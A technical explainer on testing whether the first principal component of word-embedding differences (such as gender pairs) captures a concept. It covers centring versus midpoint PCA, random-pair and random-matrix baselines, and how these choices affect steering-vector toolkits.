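# Does the first principal component of embedding differences capture a concept? Testing against random word pairs

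## What is the test, and where did it come from?

A word embedding assigns each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its vector. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText, the best-known systems of the 2010s, produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The language models behind current chatbots instead use contextual representations, computing a new vector for each word from the text around it.

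Researchers who want to find a concept like gender among these vectors often start from pairs of words that differ mainly in that concept, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". They subtract one vector from the other in each pair and look for a direction that the differences share. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives them a candidate by finding the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most, in order of variance. If the first principal component (PC1) accounts for far more of the variance than the others, researchers usually take it to be the direction of the concept.

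PCA returns a first component (PC1) for any set of vectors, and PC1 is the largest component by definition, so its size means little without a comparison. The test therefore runs the same analysis on a comparison set of word pairs with no concept in common and checks whether the concept pairs give a clearly larger PC1. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the comparison set.

### Differences, components and shares

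The practice of subtracting word vectors owes much to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They found that apple minus apples is close to car minus cars, and that king minus man plus woman is very near queen. They then built a method for answering analogy questions, which assumes that all pairs with the same relation differ by the same constant vector. With their best vectors, the method correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. This result strongly supports some regularity but only weakly supports a constant offset, because an answer counts as correct whenever the right word is the nearest one, even if the offsets agree only roughly.

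PCA is a way of asking how well they agree. Take an embedding with just two dimensions and some invented coordinates: she at (5, 3) and he at (1, 2), woman at (6, 1) and man at (2, 2), queen at (7, 5) and king at (2, 5). The three differences are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 0). PCA looks for the direction u, a vector of length one, that makes the sum of the squared projections (u · d)² over all differences d as large as possible. Along the horizontal axis the sum is 16 + 16 + 25 = 57. Along the vertical axis it is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and no slanted direction beats the horizontal one. So PC1 is horizontal, with an explained-variance share of 57/59, or 97%, and the second component has the other 3%. The list of shares in descending order is the variance spectrum. (This counts spread from zero. Most software first subtracts the average vector, which here would remove most of what the three differences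 share.)

The differences (4, 1), (−1, 4) and (3, −3) point in very different directions, yet their first principal component (PC1), which runs along a diagonal, carries 67% of the variance. That isn't evidence of a common direction, because in two dimensions PC1 always carries at least half the variance. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which lowers this minimum, but having few differences limits how far it can fall. Ten differences span at most ten directions, however many dimensions there are, so their PC1 always carries at least a tenth of the variance.

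Because the projections are squared, replacing woman minus man with man minus woman leaves the spectrum exactly the same. A large PC1 therefore means that the differences lie near one line, but checking whether they all point the same way along it requires a separate test.

### Ten pairs of words from Google News

The founding case is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). The title gives an analogy that a popular embedding produced. They wanted to remove such stereotypes while leaving the rest of the embedding usable, so they needed to find where the embedding represented gender.

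They worked with a public word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News, in 300 dimensions. They scaled every vector to length one and took the 50,000 most frequent entries. Removing very long phrases and anything with capitals, digits or punctuation left 26,377. They first used a single difference, she minus he. When they projected the names of occupations onto it, homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell at one end and maestro, skipper and protege at the other. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

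One pair is not enough because language use is "messy", as the paper puts it. In an ideal embedding, *grandmother* minus *grandfather* would equal *gal* minus *guy*, so any single pair would be enough. In a real embedding the differences are not parallel, and the paper gives three reasons. First, words have several senses. *Man* can be an exclamation, a verb (to man the station) or a word for people in general, and one can grandfather a regulation but not grandmother it. Second, pairs carry associations of their own. *Babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, by a wider margin than for other gender pairs. Third, word counts from any finite text are noisy. Combining several pairs should average out these quirks and leave what the pairs have in common.

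They chose ten pairs and checked each against human judgement. Crowd workers wrote down words they considered male or female by definition, such as waitress, and words they associated with a gender stereotype, such as sewing or football. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male suggestions from each list. For each pair, they then counted how often a suggested word lay closer to the member of the matching gender. With the pair she and he, a female word counted as a match if it lay closer to she.

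| Pair | Correct, words gendered by definition | Correct, stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

Each pair is good individually. Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran PCA on the ten differences and found that a single direction explained most of the variance. They plot the shares without printing them, but Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a Python library that measures bias in embeddings, gives figures for the same Google News vectors. PC1 explains 60.5% of the variance, followed by 12.7%, 9.9%, 4.8%, 4.1% and a tail of smaller values, so its share is almost five times the second component's. These figures follow the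 released code, which handles centring differently from the paper's description. The choice of centring greatly affects the result, as user2969402 got only 28% from the same pairs with an ordinary centred PCA in *pca on word2vec embeddings*.

The 2016 paper presents it as a hypothesis that the top component, g, captures the gender subspace, and allows that the subspace could have more than one dimension. Its closing discussion describes g as a direction that "largely captures gender". The paper's method measures the bias of a neutral word by its cosine with g, and removes bias by subtracting the word's projection onto g. Both steps assume that g captures gender. If g captured something else, the procedure would still run, but it would remove that instead.

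### What the random vectors rule out

The paper acknowledges that some decline from one component to the next is expected with ten noisy vectors. To show how much, it includes a second plot of the average spectrum over 1,000 draws of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions. It describes the decline there as "much more gradual and uniform" than in the first plot.

Those vectors came from a random number generator that used no words and took only the number of dimensions from the embedding. In 300 dimensions, two such vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine of around ±0.06. Ten exactly perpendicular vectors of equal length would give ten components with a tenth of the variance each, and the random draws come fairly close to that. A first component of 60% is far larger. The plot shows only the average and not how much single draws vary, but with a gap this large the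 variation hardly matters.

The comparison rules out sampling noise, the possibility that ten unrelated directions lined up by chance. But it implicitly assumes an isotropic baseline, in which unrelated vectors spread equally in every direction. Suppose instead that one of the embedding's 300 directions carried as much variance as the other 299 together. Then half the squared length of a typical difference between any two words would lie along that direction, and PC1 would explain about half the variance or more for ten arbitrary pairs (chair and cloud, seven and river) that have nothing to do with gender. Subtracting word vectors doesn't prevent this, because it cancels a vector that all words share but leaves a direction along which they vary.

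The 2016 figure shows only that the ten gender differences line up far better than isotropic noise. They might do so because they are gender pairs, or just because they are pairs of words from the Google News embedding. The figure doesn't show how stretched that embedding is. Finding out requires subtracting the vectors of real words from each other, as *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) later did with randomly chosen pairs.

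Some later work used a fixed threshold instead of a comparison. Responsibly's code, for example, does not return a PCA direction if PC1 carries less than half the variance. The three scattered vectors in the two-dimensional example would meet this threshold, but the gender directions in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* would not. Using nine of the ten original pairs, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found first components of 32% to 42% in four language models. They accepted these directions after further checks, which included ten random word pairs on one of the models. A fixed threshold cannot distinguish these cases because how large a share should be expected depends on the number of pairs and the space they come from.

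Researchers have long applied the procedure to more than single words. They now feed a model pairs of contrasting prompts, record its internal vectors, and subtract one vector from the other in each pair. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes PC1 of these differences as one of two prominent ways to get a concept's direction. The other is the mean difference, which for pairs is the average of the difference vectors. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for changing a model's behaviour with such directions, implements two versions of PCA, one on the differences themselves and one on each vector minus the midpoint of its pair. Both works then have to use labelled examples to fix the sign of PC1, for the reason given above.

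### Three claims in one

Saying that PC1 isolates gender means claiming that the word pairs share a direction, that this direction represents gender, and that gender isn't represented anywhere else. A comparison of variance is direct evidence only about the first claim, though people tend to assert all three from a single spectrum.

Even a perfect baseline would not show what the shared direction represents. PCA has no access to the label the researcher had in mind, and the ten differences could share more than gender. In news text, for instance, the male word of a pair is probably often the more frequent one, so the differences could also share frequency if the embedding encodes it. Evidence about what the direction represents has to come from outside the spectrum, and the 2016 paper offers some. The accuracies in the table help less than they seem to, because they test each pair separately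 and never test g. The average absolute cosine between g and 327 occupation words was 0.08. The paper presents this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but a random direction in 300 dimensions would already give about 0.05 with isotropic vectors. The debiasing result is more persuasive. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she-he analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards, which is hard to explain if g has nothing to do with gender. However, the full procedure also makes the two words of each pair equal outside g, so the drop can't be attributed to g alone.

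Bolukbasi and colleagues report a counterexample to the idea that gender lies only along g. They describe the special closeness of babysit to grandmother as a gender bias that g does not cover. The spectrum could not have settled the question. If PC1 holds 60% of the variance of the gender differences, the other 40% lies in other directions, and we can't tell from the shares how much of that is noise and how much is more gender.

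In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They report that PC1 explains about 48% of the variance and the first five components explain nearly 80%. They then deleted components from the word vectors and measured bias in two ways. Direct bias, the average size of the projection of neutral words onto the gender direction, fell almost to zero in all three embeddings once PC1 was removed. This result is not very informative, because if the gender direction is PC1, deleting PC1 necessarily makes the projection zero. Their other measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), does not use PC1. It compares how similar two groups of target words are, on average, to each of two sets of attribute words. The WEAT score fell slowly and unevenly as they removed more components, and removing any single component,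 including PC1, made little difference.

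## How should the first component be computed?

For the same ten gender pairs, the first component explained 60.5% of the variance in Responsibly's demo and 28% in user2969402's attempt. The two analyses passed different vectors to standard PCA software, which mattered because the software centres the vectors by subtracting their average.

### What centring removes

We can write each difference vector as dᵢ = m + eᵢ, where m is the mean difference and eᵢ is the residual for pair i. If the pairs share a concept, it should show up in m. The residuals sum to zero because m is the mean.

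Without centring, PCA works from the second-moment matrix, which is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all pairs. Substituting m + eᵢ gives four terms, and the two cross terms vanish because the residuals average zero. This leaves

average of dᵢdᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + C,

where C is the covariance matrix of the residuals and describes how the pairs differ from each other. Centring subtracts m from every difference. It therefore deletes mmᵀ, the contribution of the shared part, and PCA then sees only C.

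The differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0) have the same horizontal component and differ only vertically. Without centring, the squared projections sum to 27 horizontally and 2 vertically, so PC1 is horizontal and has 27/29, or 93%, of the total. Subtracting the mean (3, 0) leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so PC1 becomes vertical and has 100% of the variance. The centred analysis therefore looks better if we compare only the spectra, even though its PC1 is perpendicular to the direction the pairs share.

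Centring the differences becomes a bigger problem the more closely the pairs agree. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) covers the limiting case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference is then that vector, but the centred differences are all zero, so they have no first component.

Centring does not always remove the concept. Pairs can share a direction but differ in how far apart their two members lie along it, and centring preserves that variation. For example, the differences (2, 0), (6, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1) have the mean (4, 0), and after centring PC1 is still horizontal, with 80% of the variance. But PCA finds the direction here only because the distance along it varies between pairs, and we can't tell from the spectrum whether variation is of this kind or is just a quirk of the word list.

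### Midpoints instead of differences

According to a comment in Responsibly's code, Bolukbasi and colleagues mistakenly describe a PCA of the ten differences. Their released program instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both word vectors and runs PCA on the resulting twenty vectors.

For two words a and b, subtracting the midpoint (a + b)/2 leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which are half the pair's difference in each direction. The twenty vectors average zero, so the software's centring step doesn't change them. Reversing a vector doesn't change its contribution to the matrix, so the result is the uncentred matrix from above divided by four, with the same components and shares. The three-pair example becomes six vectors, and PC1 is again horizontal with 27/29 of the total.

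"Mistake" is therefore too strong. The text and the code agree as long as nobody centres the differences, and the midpoint version does appear later in the 2016 paper, as the first step of the debiasing algorithm. That step accepts sets of words of any size, so the method can also handle biases such as race or religion, where the words may not come in pairs. However, the paper doesn't warn readers against centring the differences. Its repository, *Debiaswe*, supplies the ten pairs as a file, and anyone who passes their differences to a standard PCA routine will centre them without meaning to.

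user2969402, who posted the 28% result on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found 25% and 19% for the next two components. With no dominant component, the spectrum looked more like the paper's plot for random vectors than its plot for gender.

These figures are compatible with the 60.5%. Interlacing, a standard result in linear algebra, implies that deleting mmᵀ shrinks each component, but not below the original size of the next one. The second component in Responsibly's spectrum has 12.7% of the total, so after centring the largest component must be at least 12.7% of the original total and the second largest at most 12.7%. If they are 28% and 25% of what remains, and both analyses scaled the vectors in the same way, then between 45% and 51% of the original total remains, and the mean difference accounted for about half. For ten differences of equal length, that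 would mean an average cosine of about 0.45 between one difference and another. The gender pairs therefore do share a direction, which the failed replication removed by subtracting the mean.

The number of components in a published spectrum sometimes shows which version a paper used. Centring ten differences leaves at most nine components, because the other nine centred vectors determine the last. Subtracting each pair's midpoint instead can leave ten. The demo's spectrum has a tenth component, with 0.8% of the variance, so it wasn't computed from centred differences.

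*word2vec gender bias* (2021) reports the same problem. Plain PCA on the differences did not give a gender vector, and the post suggests that the differences are so close to each other that PCA picks up noise. Adding a reversed copy of every difference fixed this, though the author was "not 100% sure" that the step was legitimate. It is legitimate because the reversed copies produce the half-differences at twice the length, so the spectrum is the same as with midpoints.

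The post also rejects running PCA on the gendered words without pairing them. "Boy" and "queen" differ in much more than gender, and subtracting one overall average from all the words leaves those other differences in place. Subtracting each pair's midpoint removes what the two words have in common, such as royalty for "king" and "queen".

Software documentation often leaves out the centring step. In Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.visualize.pca_components*, the description mentions a PCA of differences, but the code centres each pair on its midpoint. WEFE, another library for studying bias in embeddings, also uses midpoints. AllenNLP's *bias_direction* documentation page defines a concept's direction as the first principal component of the difference vectors and doesn't mention centring.

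Kresin and colleagues say they assume the differences average zero, and they build their matrix directly from them. Taken literally, the assumption would mean that m is zero and that male and female words have no consistent difference on average. Their formula is uncentred, so if their code follows it, the 48% they report for PC1 includes the shared part.

### Why centring barely affects random pairs

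When words are paired at random, "chair minus cloud" is as likely as "cloud minus chair", so the expected average difference is zero. In a sample of n random pairs, the squared length of the average is about 1/n of the typical squared length of a difference. Centring subtracts this average from every difference, so it removes about a tenth of the total squared length from ten random pairs and about a hundredth from a hundred. It removes about half from the gender pairs, whose differences are all taken in the same order, male to female or the reverse.

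Centring therefore biases the comparison against the concept. It removes the direction that the concept pairs share but barely changes the random pairs, so pairs with a real shared direction can look like chance. Centring can also produce a false positive. If the pronoun pairs in a gender list differ in one way and the noun pairs in a slightly different way, the contrast between these two groups may dominate the first component after centring. That component may then easily beat the random pairs without being the direction that all the pairs share.

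Centring also makes the answer depend on the order of the words within each pair. If we swap the two words of the middle pair in the three-pair example, their difference changes from (3, −1) to (−3, 1). The uncentred spectrum stays the same, but the centred PC1 rotates from vertical to within 5 degrees of horizontal and now accounts for 98% of the variance.

Another remedy is to flip the sign of each difference at random, which gives the concept pairs the same arbitrary order as the random ones. This works well with many pairs but is unreliable with few. If eight of ten gender differences point one way and two the other, their average is still about 0.6m, and centring removes 36% of the shared part's contribution. A split at least that uneven happens 11% of the time. With three pairs, all the signs come out the same one time in four, and flipping then has no effect. Entering every difference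 with both signs, as the midpoint construction does, avoids this problem, as does turning centring off.

### Long and short differences

PCA squares the projections, so a long difference counts for much more than a short one. If one of ten perpendicular differences is three times as long as the others, it contributes 9 of the 18 units of squared length. PC1 then has half the variance, even though no two differences point in a similar direction. That share would just meet the 50% threshold in Responsibly's code.

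Scaling every word vector to length one, as both Responsibly and WEFE do, only partly solves this. The squared length of the difference between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a pair of words with a cosine of 0.8 contributes 0.4, while a pair with a cosine of 0.5 contributes 1, two and a half times as much. The pairs whose words are least alike still have the most influence on PC1, and these may well be the pairs that differ in more than the concept.

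The alternative is to scale the differences themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this, according to the caption of their spectrum plot, so their plotted shares may not match the 60.5% exactly. Every pair then has equal weight, and PC1's share is the average squared cosine between PC1 and the differences. A share of 60% corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.77, ignoring sign. The drawback is that a pair of nearly identical vectors counts as much as any other pair, even though their short difference may be mostly noise. Either choice is defensible if the random pairs get the same treatment, but scaling the differences seems safer for this test because it prevents one long difference from producing a high share when the pairs don't agree.

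### When PC1 matches the mean difference

Whether PC1 agrees with the mean difference depends on the two terms in mmᵀ + C.

Suppose first that m is perpendicular to all the residuals. Then m is one of the principal directions, the variance along it is |m|², and the remaining components are those of C. PC1 points along m exactly when |m|² is larger than the variance of the residuals along the direction in which they vary most. In the three-pair example, |m|² is 9 and the largest residual variance is 2/3, so PC1 points along the mean difference.

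The differences (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0) also share a horizontal component, and their mean, (1, 0), points along it. But |m|² is only 1, while the residual variance is 8/3, so the uncentred PC1 is vertical and accounts for 8/11, or 73%, of the total. Leaving out centring doesn't help here because the component the pairs share is small compared with their variation along one other direction. A large uncentred PC1 can therefore also miss the direction that the pairs share.

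In real data, m is rarely perpendicular to the residuals, so PC1 gradually tilts away from m. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (1, −1) have mean (2, 0) and residuals (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie along a line at 45 degrees to the mean. PC1 is tilted 13 degrees from the mean toward that line.

How far it tilts follows from the definition of a principal component. If v is PC1 and λ is its variance, then (mmᵀ + C)v = λv. As long as v is not perpendicular to m, this rearranges to

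v is proportional to (λI − C)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. To read this, split m into parts along the principal directions of the residuals. PC1 contains the same parts, each multiplied by 1/(λ − γ), where γ is the residual variance in that direction. The multiplier is largest where γ is largest, so PC1 is the mean difference with extra weight on the directions in which the pairs disagree most. This is useful if the pairs disagree because some express the concept more strongly than others. If they disagree because they come from different topics, it pulls PC1 towards topic.

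Computing both vectors and their cosine takes one more line of code. If the cosine is near 1 or −1, the choice between them hardly matters. If it is near zero, PC1 describes how the pairs differ from each other, and even a large share is weak evidence of a common direction.

### The same choice in steering toolkits

Many researchers now compute these directions to steer a language model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. *Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit for steering, uses PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an option. PCA on differences was also the strongest method in the main comparison of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026).

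Centring is easy to overlook when describing a PCA method. *EasySteer*, by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), has two PCA variants, one using midpoints ("Center PCA") and one using differences ("Diff PCA"), but its formulas don't specify whether Diff PCA centres the differences. By the algebra above, the two variants give the same direction if it doesn't, and can give perpendicular directions if it does.

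Xu and colleagues then fix the sign of the component v by projecting all the positive and negative examples onto it, and reversing v if the positive average is lower. If v has length one, the gap between those averages equals m · v, so the mean difference m determines the sign. If centring has left v perpendicular to m, the gap is zero and the rule can't determine the sign, so the steering vector could push the model in either direction.

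Some recent methods deliberately centre the differences. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one variant stacks the activation differences, centres them, and combines the leading principal directions, weighted by their explained-variance shares. It then rescales the result to the length of the mean difference, m. If the centring subtracts the average over prompts, as it normally would, the vector's direction comes from the residuals.

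*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses a matrix for each class of prompts that deliberately includes both the variation within the class and the displacement of the class average from the overall centre, which is the same kind of sum as mmᵀ + C. The method uses these matrices to pick a subspace in which the target class stands out from the others, then projects the target's displacement onto that subspace to get the steering vector. The mean therefore still determines the direction within the subspace.

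Centring the differences before PCA can remove the concept direction. The clearest example comes from repeng, a Python library for extracting and applying steering vectors. *Two bugs in repeng* describes an attempt to find a vector for a single concept by holding the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varying the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. If p is the model's state for the fixed prompt and nᵢ its state for baseline word i, every difference is p − nᵢ. The mean difference is p minus the average baseline state, which is the intended ocean direction. The library's PCA centres the differences, which cancels p and leaves only the variation among the baseline words.

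The measurements agree with this. The absolute cosine between the library's direction and PC1 of the negative examples alone was 1.000 at every layer, as it must be. The direction was also unstable. Its split-half stability, which compares the results from two halves of the data, was roughly 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the mean difference. The author recommends the mean difference for this design and rightly limits the finding to it, making no claim about repeng's normal use, where the positive prompts also vary. When both sides vary, centring still removes m, but the residuals can contain the concept if some pairs express it more strongly than others, and whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

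The same report also describes a problem unrelated to centring. For vectors of more than 500 numbers, which covers most language models, repeng's PCA routine used a randomized approximate algorithm, and the library did not fix the seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on every run. For strong concepts the change was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Setting `svd_solver='full'`, a one-line change, selects the exact algorithm instead.

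## How large a first component does chance produce?

For pairs with nothing in common, the size of PC1 depends on the number of pairs and dimensions, and even more on where the unrelated vectors come from.

### Noise that favours no direction

The cosines between n vectors of length one, each pointing in a random direction in d dimensions, form an n-by-n table with ones down the diagonal. Each component's share of the explained variance is an eigenvalue of this table divided by n. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, each component would have a share of 1/n. With random vectors, PC1 has a larger share because PCA finds the direction in which their accidental cosines add up the most.

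The Marčenko–Pastur law of 1967 describes how far chance spreads the eigenvalues. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates it with 1,000 random vectors in 500 dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the law gives sample eigenvalues from 0.09 to 2.9. The textbook warns that someone could mistake this spread for structure in the data.

For n random vectors whose coordinates all have variance one, Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, puts the largest eigenvalue at about (√n + √d)². The eigenvalues add up to about nd, so dividing gives

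share of PC1 ≈ (1 + √(n/d))² / n.

For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the first component captures 14% of the variance. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for the internal vectors of language models, it captures 11%, barely above the minimum of 10%.

The formula describes a limit in which n and d both grow, and it is slightly too high for short lists. With Johnstone's correction, the average share for ten vectors in 300 dimensions is about 13.4%, and only one draw in a hundred exceeds 15%. In his simulations, the corrected approximation was informative for as few as five vectors in five dimensions. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* extends the result to cases where the dimensions far outnumber the vectors. In *Estimating Tail Probabilities of the Ratio of the Largest Eigenvalue*, He and Xu (2017) study the share itself and caution that the approximation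 can be inaccurate at small sizes. Simulation easily avoids this problem, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used it with 1,000 draws.

The 60.5% for the ten gender pairs is far outside this range, and so is the 28% that user2969402 got after centring. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* that centring n random vectors is equivalent to starting with n − 1 of them. Chance would therefore give about 15% after centring. Some of the excess may come from differences of unequal length, but it shows that the isotropic baseline is easy to exceed, even after the mean difference has been removed.

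Chance produces much larger components in fewer dimensions. Johnstone reports eigenvalues beginning 3.07, 1.40 and 1.12 for a single draw of ten random vectors in ten dimensions. PC1 has 41% of the total variance and is more than twice as large as the second component. According to his later review, *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, 6% of draws this size have a top eigenvalue above 4.25, or about 42% of the average total. If a 300-dimensional embedding had most of its variance in ten or so directions, its random word-pair differences would behave more like this example than like isotropic noise in 300 dimensions.

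### Pairs that partly agree

Now suppose that the differences do share something, so that any two of them have the same positive cosine c. The table has ones on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Multiplying it by a list of n ones gives 1 + (n − 1)c in every row, so that is one eigenvalue. Multiplying it by any list of numbers that sum to zero returns the same list times 1 − c, so the other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − c. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) gives the same values for equally correlated variables. Dividing the largest by n gives

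share of PC1 = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n = c + (1 − c)/n.

The list of ones gives every difference the same weight, so in this idealised case PC1 is parallel to the mean difference.

With c = 0.3, PC1 has 37% of the variance for ten pairs and 31% for a hundred, although the pairs agree equally well in both lists. As the list grows, this share falls towards c, the limit that *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population* (2022) gives for the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of variables. The ratio of PC1's variance to the second component's rises from about 5 with ten pairs to 44 with a hundred. Adding pairs can therefore make the concept look weaker when measured by PC1's share and stronger when measured by the ratio.

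| Number of pairs | Isotropic noise, 300 dimensions | Isotropic noise, 4,096 dimensions | All cosines 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 21% | 44% |
| 10 | 14% | 11% | 37% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 32% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 31% |

As the number of pairs grows, the chance level falls much faster than the concept's share, so 31% from a hundred pairs is far stronger evidence than 37% from ten. Shares from lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, and a baseline needs as many pairs as the concept list.

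One way to compare two published results is to convert each share back into a cosine, c = (n × share − 1)/(n − 1). The 60.5% for ten gender pairs becomes 0.56. Real cosines vary, and 0.56 is an upper limit on their average because PC1 has at least as much variance as the direction of the mean difference. That limit is consistent with the average of about 0.45 inferred earlier from the effect of centring. *Graph of Graphs* (2023) gives a bound in the other direction, which implies that at least one difference has an average absolute cosine of 0.56 or more with the rest. Both bounds assume that the differences have equal length.

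### What random word pairs measure

Differences between real words reflect the uneven variance of their embedding, and a short calculation shows how. Let x and y be the vectors of two words drawn independently from the vocabulary, which has average vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Write x = μ + a and y = μ + b. The average μ cancels in the difference, leaving a − b, and

(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ − abᵀ − baᵀ.

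The first two terms each average Σ, and the last two average zero because the words are independent. The differences therefore have mean zero and covariance 2Σ. Doubling a covariance matrix doubles every component's variance but leaves its share of the total unchanged, so with enough random pairs the shares match those of the centred vocabulary. We could find them without drawing any pairs, by running PCA on all the word vectors.

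If one direction carries 40% of the vocabulary's variance, the first principal component of random-pair differences will explain about 40% of their variance, even though the pairs share no concept. This baseline also depends on how the researcher samples the words. Frequent words, or words for people, have their own covariance matrix, so their baseline may be quite different from that of the whole vocabulary.

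With few pairs, PC1's share is higher and varies widely between samples. Suppose that the embedding has 300 dimensions, that the other 60% of its variance is spread evenly, and that positions along each direction follow a normal distribution. Ten random pairs then give a PC1 share of about 46% on average, since noise adds to the dominant direction's variance. About nine in ten samples fall between 29% and 59%, depending on how far apart the two words in each pair happen to lie along that direction. One set of random pairs is therefore a poor baseline, so the comparison needs many sets. Ten concept pairs whose differences all have a cosine of 0.3 with one another would have a PC1 share of 37%, which is well above the share for isotropic noise but within the usual range for these random pairs.

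Scaling every difference to length one also lowers this baseline. In the same example, the first component's share with many pairs falls from 40% to about 28%, because scaling shrinks the differences that extend furthest along the dominant direction.

The random-pair baseline can also be too strict. Along any direction, the variance of the difference between two words is 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of single words and r is the correlation between the positions of the two partners. For random pairs, r is zero. Partners in a concept pair are usually similar. When Bolukbasi and colleagues generated analogies, they accepted only words within 60 degrees of each other, which they describe as significantly closer than two random words. If the embedding's dominant direction reflects topic, and partners have a correlation of 0.9 along it, their differences have only a tenth of the variance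 that random pairs have along that direction. A concept list could then have a real shared direction that explains 37% of the variance in its differences, and still fall below the 46% that PC1 explains for random pairs, even though that PC1 points in a different direction.

The directions of the two components are therefore worth comparing, as well as their shares of variance. If the concept's PC1 is nearly parallel to the PC1 of random pairs, the embedding's general shape is a plausible explanation for it. If the two are nearly perpendicular, a large share for the random PC1 doesn't explain the concept's PC1, even if that share is larger than the concept's.

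### When PC1 points near the true direction

Even if the pairs share a direction, the PC1 of a short list is only an estimate of it. Statisticians study the error with the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced. In its simplest form, every vector is the sum of a random amount of signal along one fixed direction u and noise with variance one in every direction. The spike β is the variance of the signal. The error depends on the size of β relative to γ = d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of vectors.

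PC1 tells us something about u only if β exceeds √γ. This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. A spike below it leaves no visible trace in the spectrum, and PC1 tends to be perpendicular to u. Above it, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives these limits:

variance along PC1 → (1 + β)(1 + γ/β)

squared cosine between PC1 and u → (1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β)

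With ten pairs in 300 dimensions and a spike of 60 times the noise variance, γ is 30 and the threshold is about 5.5, so the spike is well above it. The squared cosine between PC1 and the true direction is (1 − 30/3,600)/(1 + 30/60), or 0.661, and the cosine is 0.81. PC1 is therefore about 36 degrees away from the true direction, and about a third of its squared length is noise. The variance along PC1 is 61 × 1.5 = 91.5 out of a total of 360, a share of 25%, while the true direction's share is only 61/360, or 17%. PCA overstates the share because it fits PC1 to the noise in these ten vectors as well as to the signal.

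With a hundred pairs, PC1's share of the variance drops to 18%, but its cosine with the true direction rises to 0.98. So PC1 can be a much better estimate even when it explains less of the variance. More dimensions make the estimate worse. In 4,096 dimensions, the same spike and ten pairs give a cosine of only 0.34 and a share of 11.5%, which is almost the same share as isotropic noise gives.

*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) studies this problem when the number of vectors is fixed and the number of dimensions grows. According to the summary in *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012), PC1 approaches the true direction if the spike grows faster than the number of dimensions, and becomes perpendicular to it if the spike grows more slowly. A ten-pair list that works in a 300-dimensional embedding may therefore be too short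 for a model with thousands of dimensions, unless the concept's variance grows with the number of dimensions.

These formulas are also limits, so they are only approximate for ten vectors. Shen and colleagues use a slightly different limit, which gives 0.82 for the worked example. They also show that with few vectors the angle remains random even as the number of dimensions grows. In the worked example, the cosine falls between about 0.66 and 0.89 in nine draws out of ten, mostly because the amount of signal varies from vector to vector. Concept pairs that all differ by the same amount avoid most of this randomness. For such pairs, the squared length of the mean difference, |m|², replaces β in the uncentred analysis, and the formulas stay the same.

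The mean difference has no threshold. Its squared cosine with the true direction is about β/(β + γ) under the same assumptions, which again gives 0.82 in the example. The two methods are nearly equal for a strong concept, but the mean difference is better for a weak one because it uses the order of the words in each pair, which PC1 ignores. With a spike of 5, just under the threshold, PC1 is nearly useless, while the mean difference still has a cosine of 0.38 with the true direction. This is a good reason to prefer the mean difference when the order is known and the list is short.

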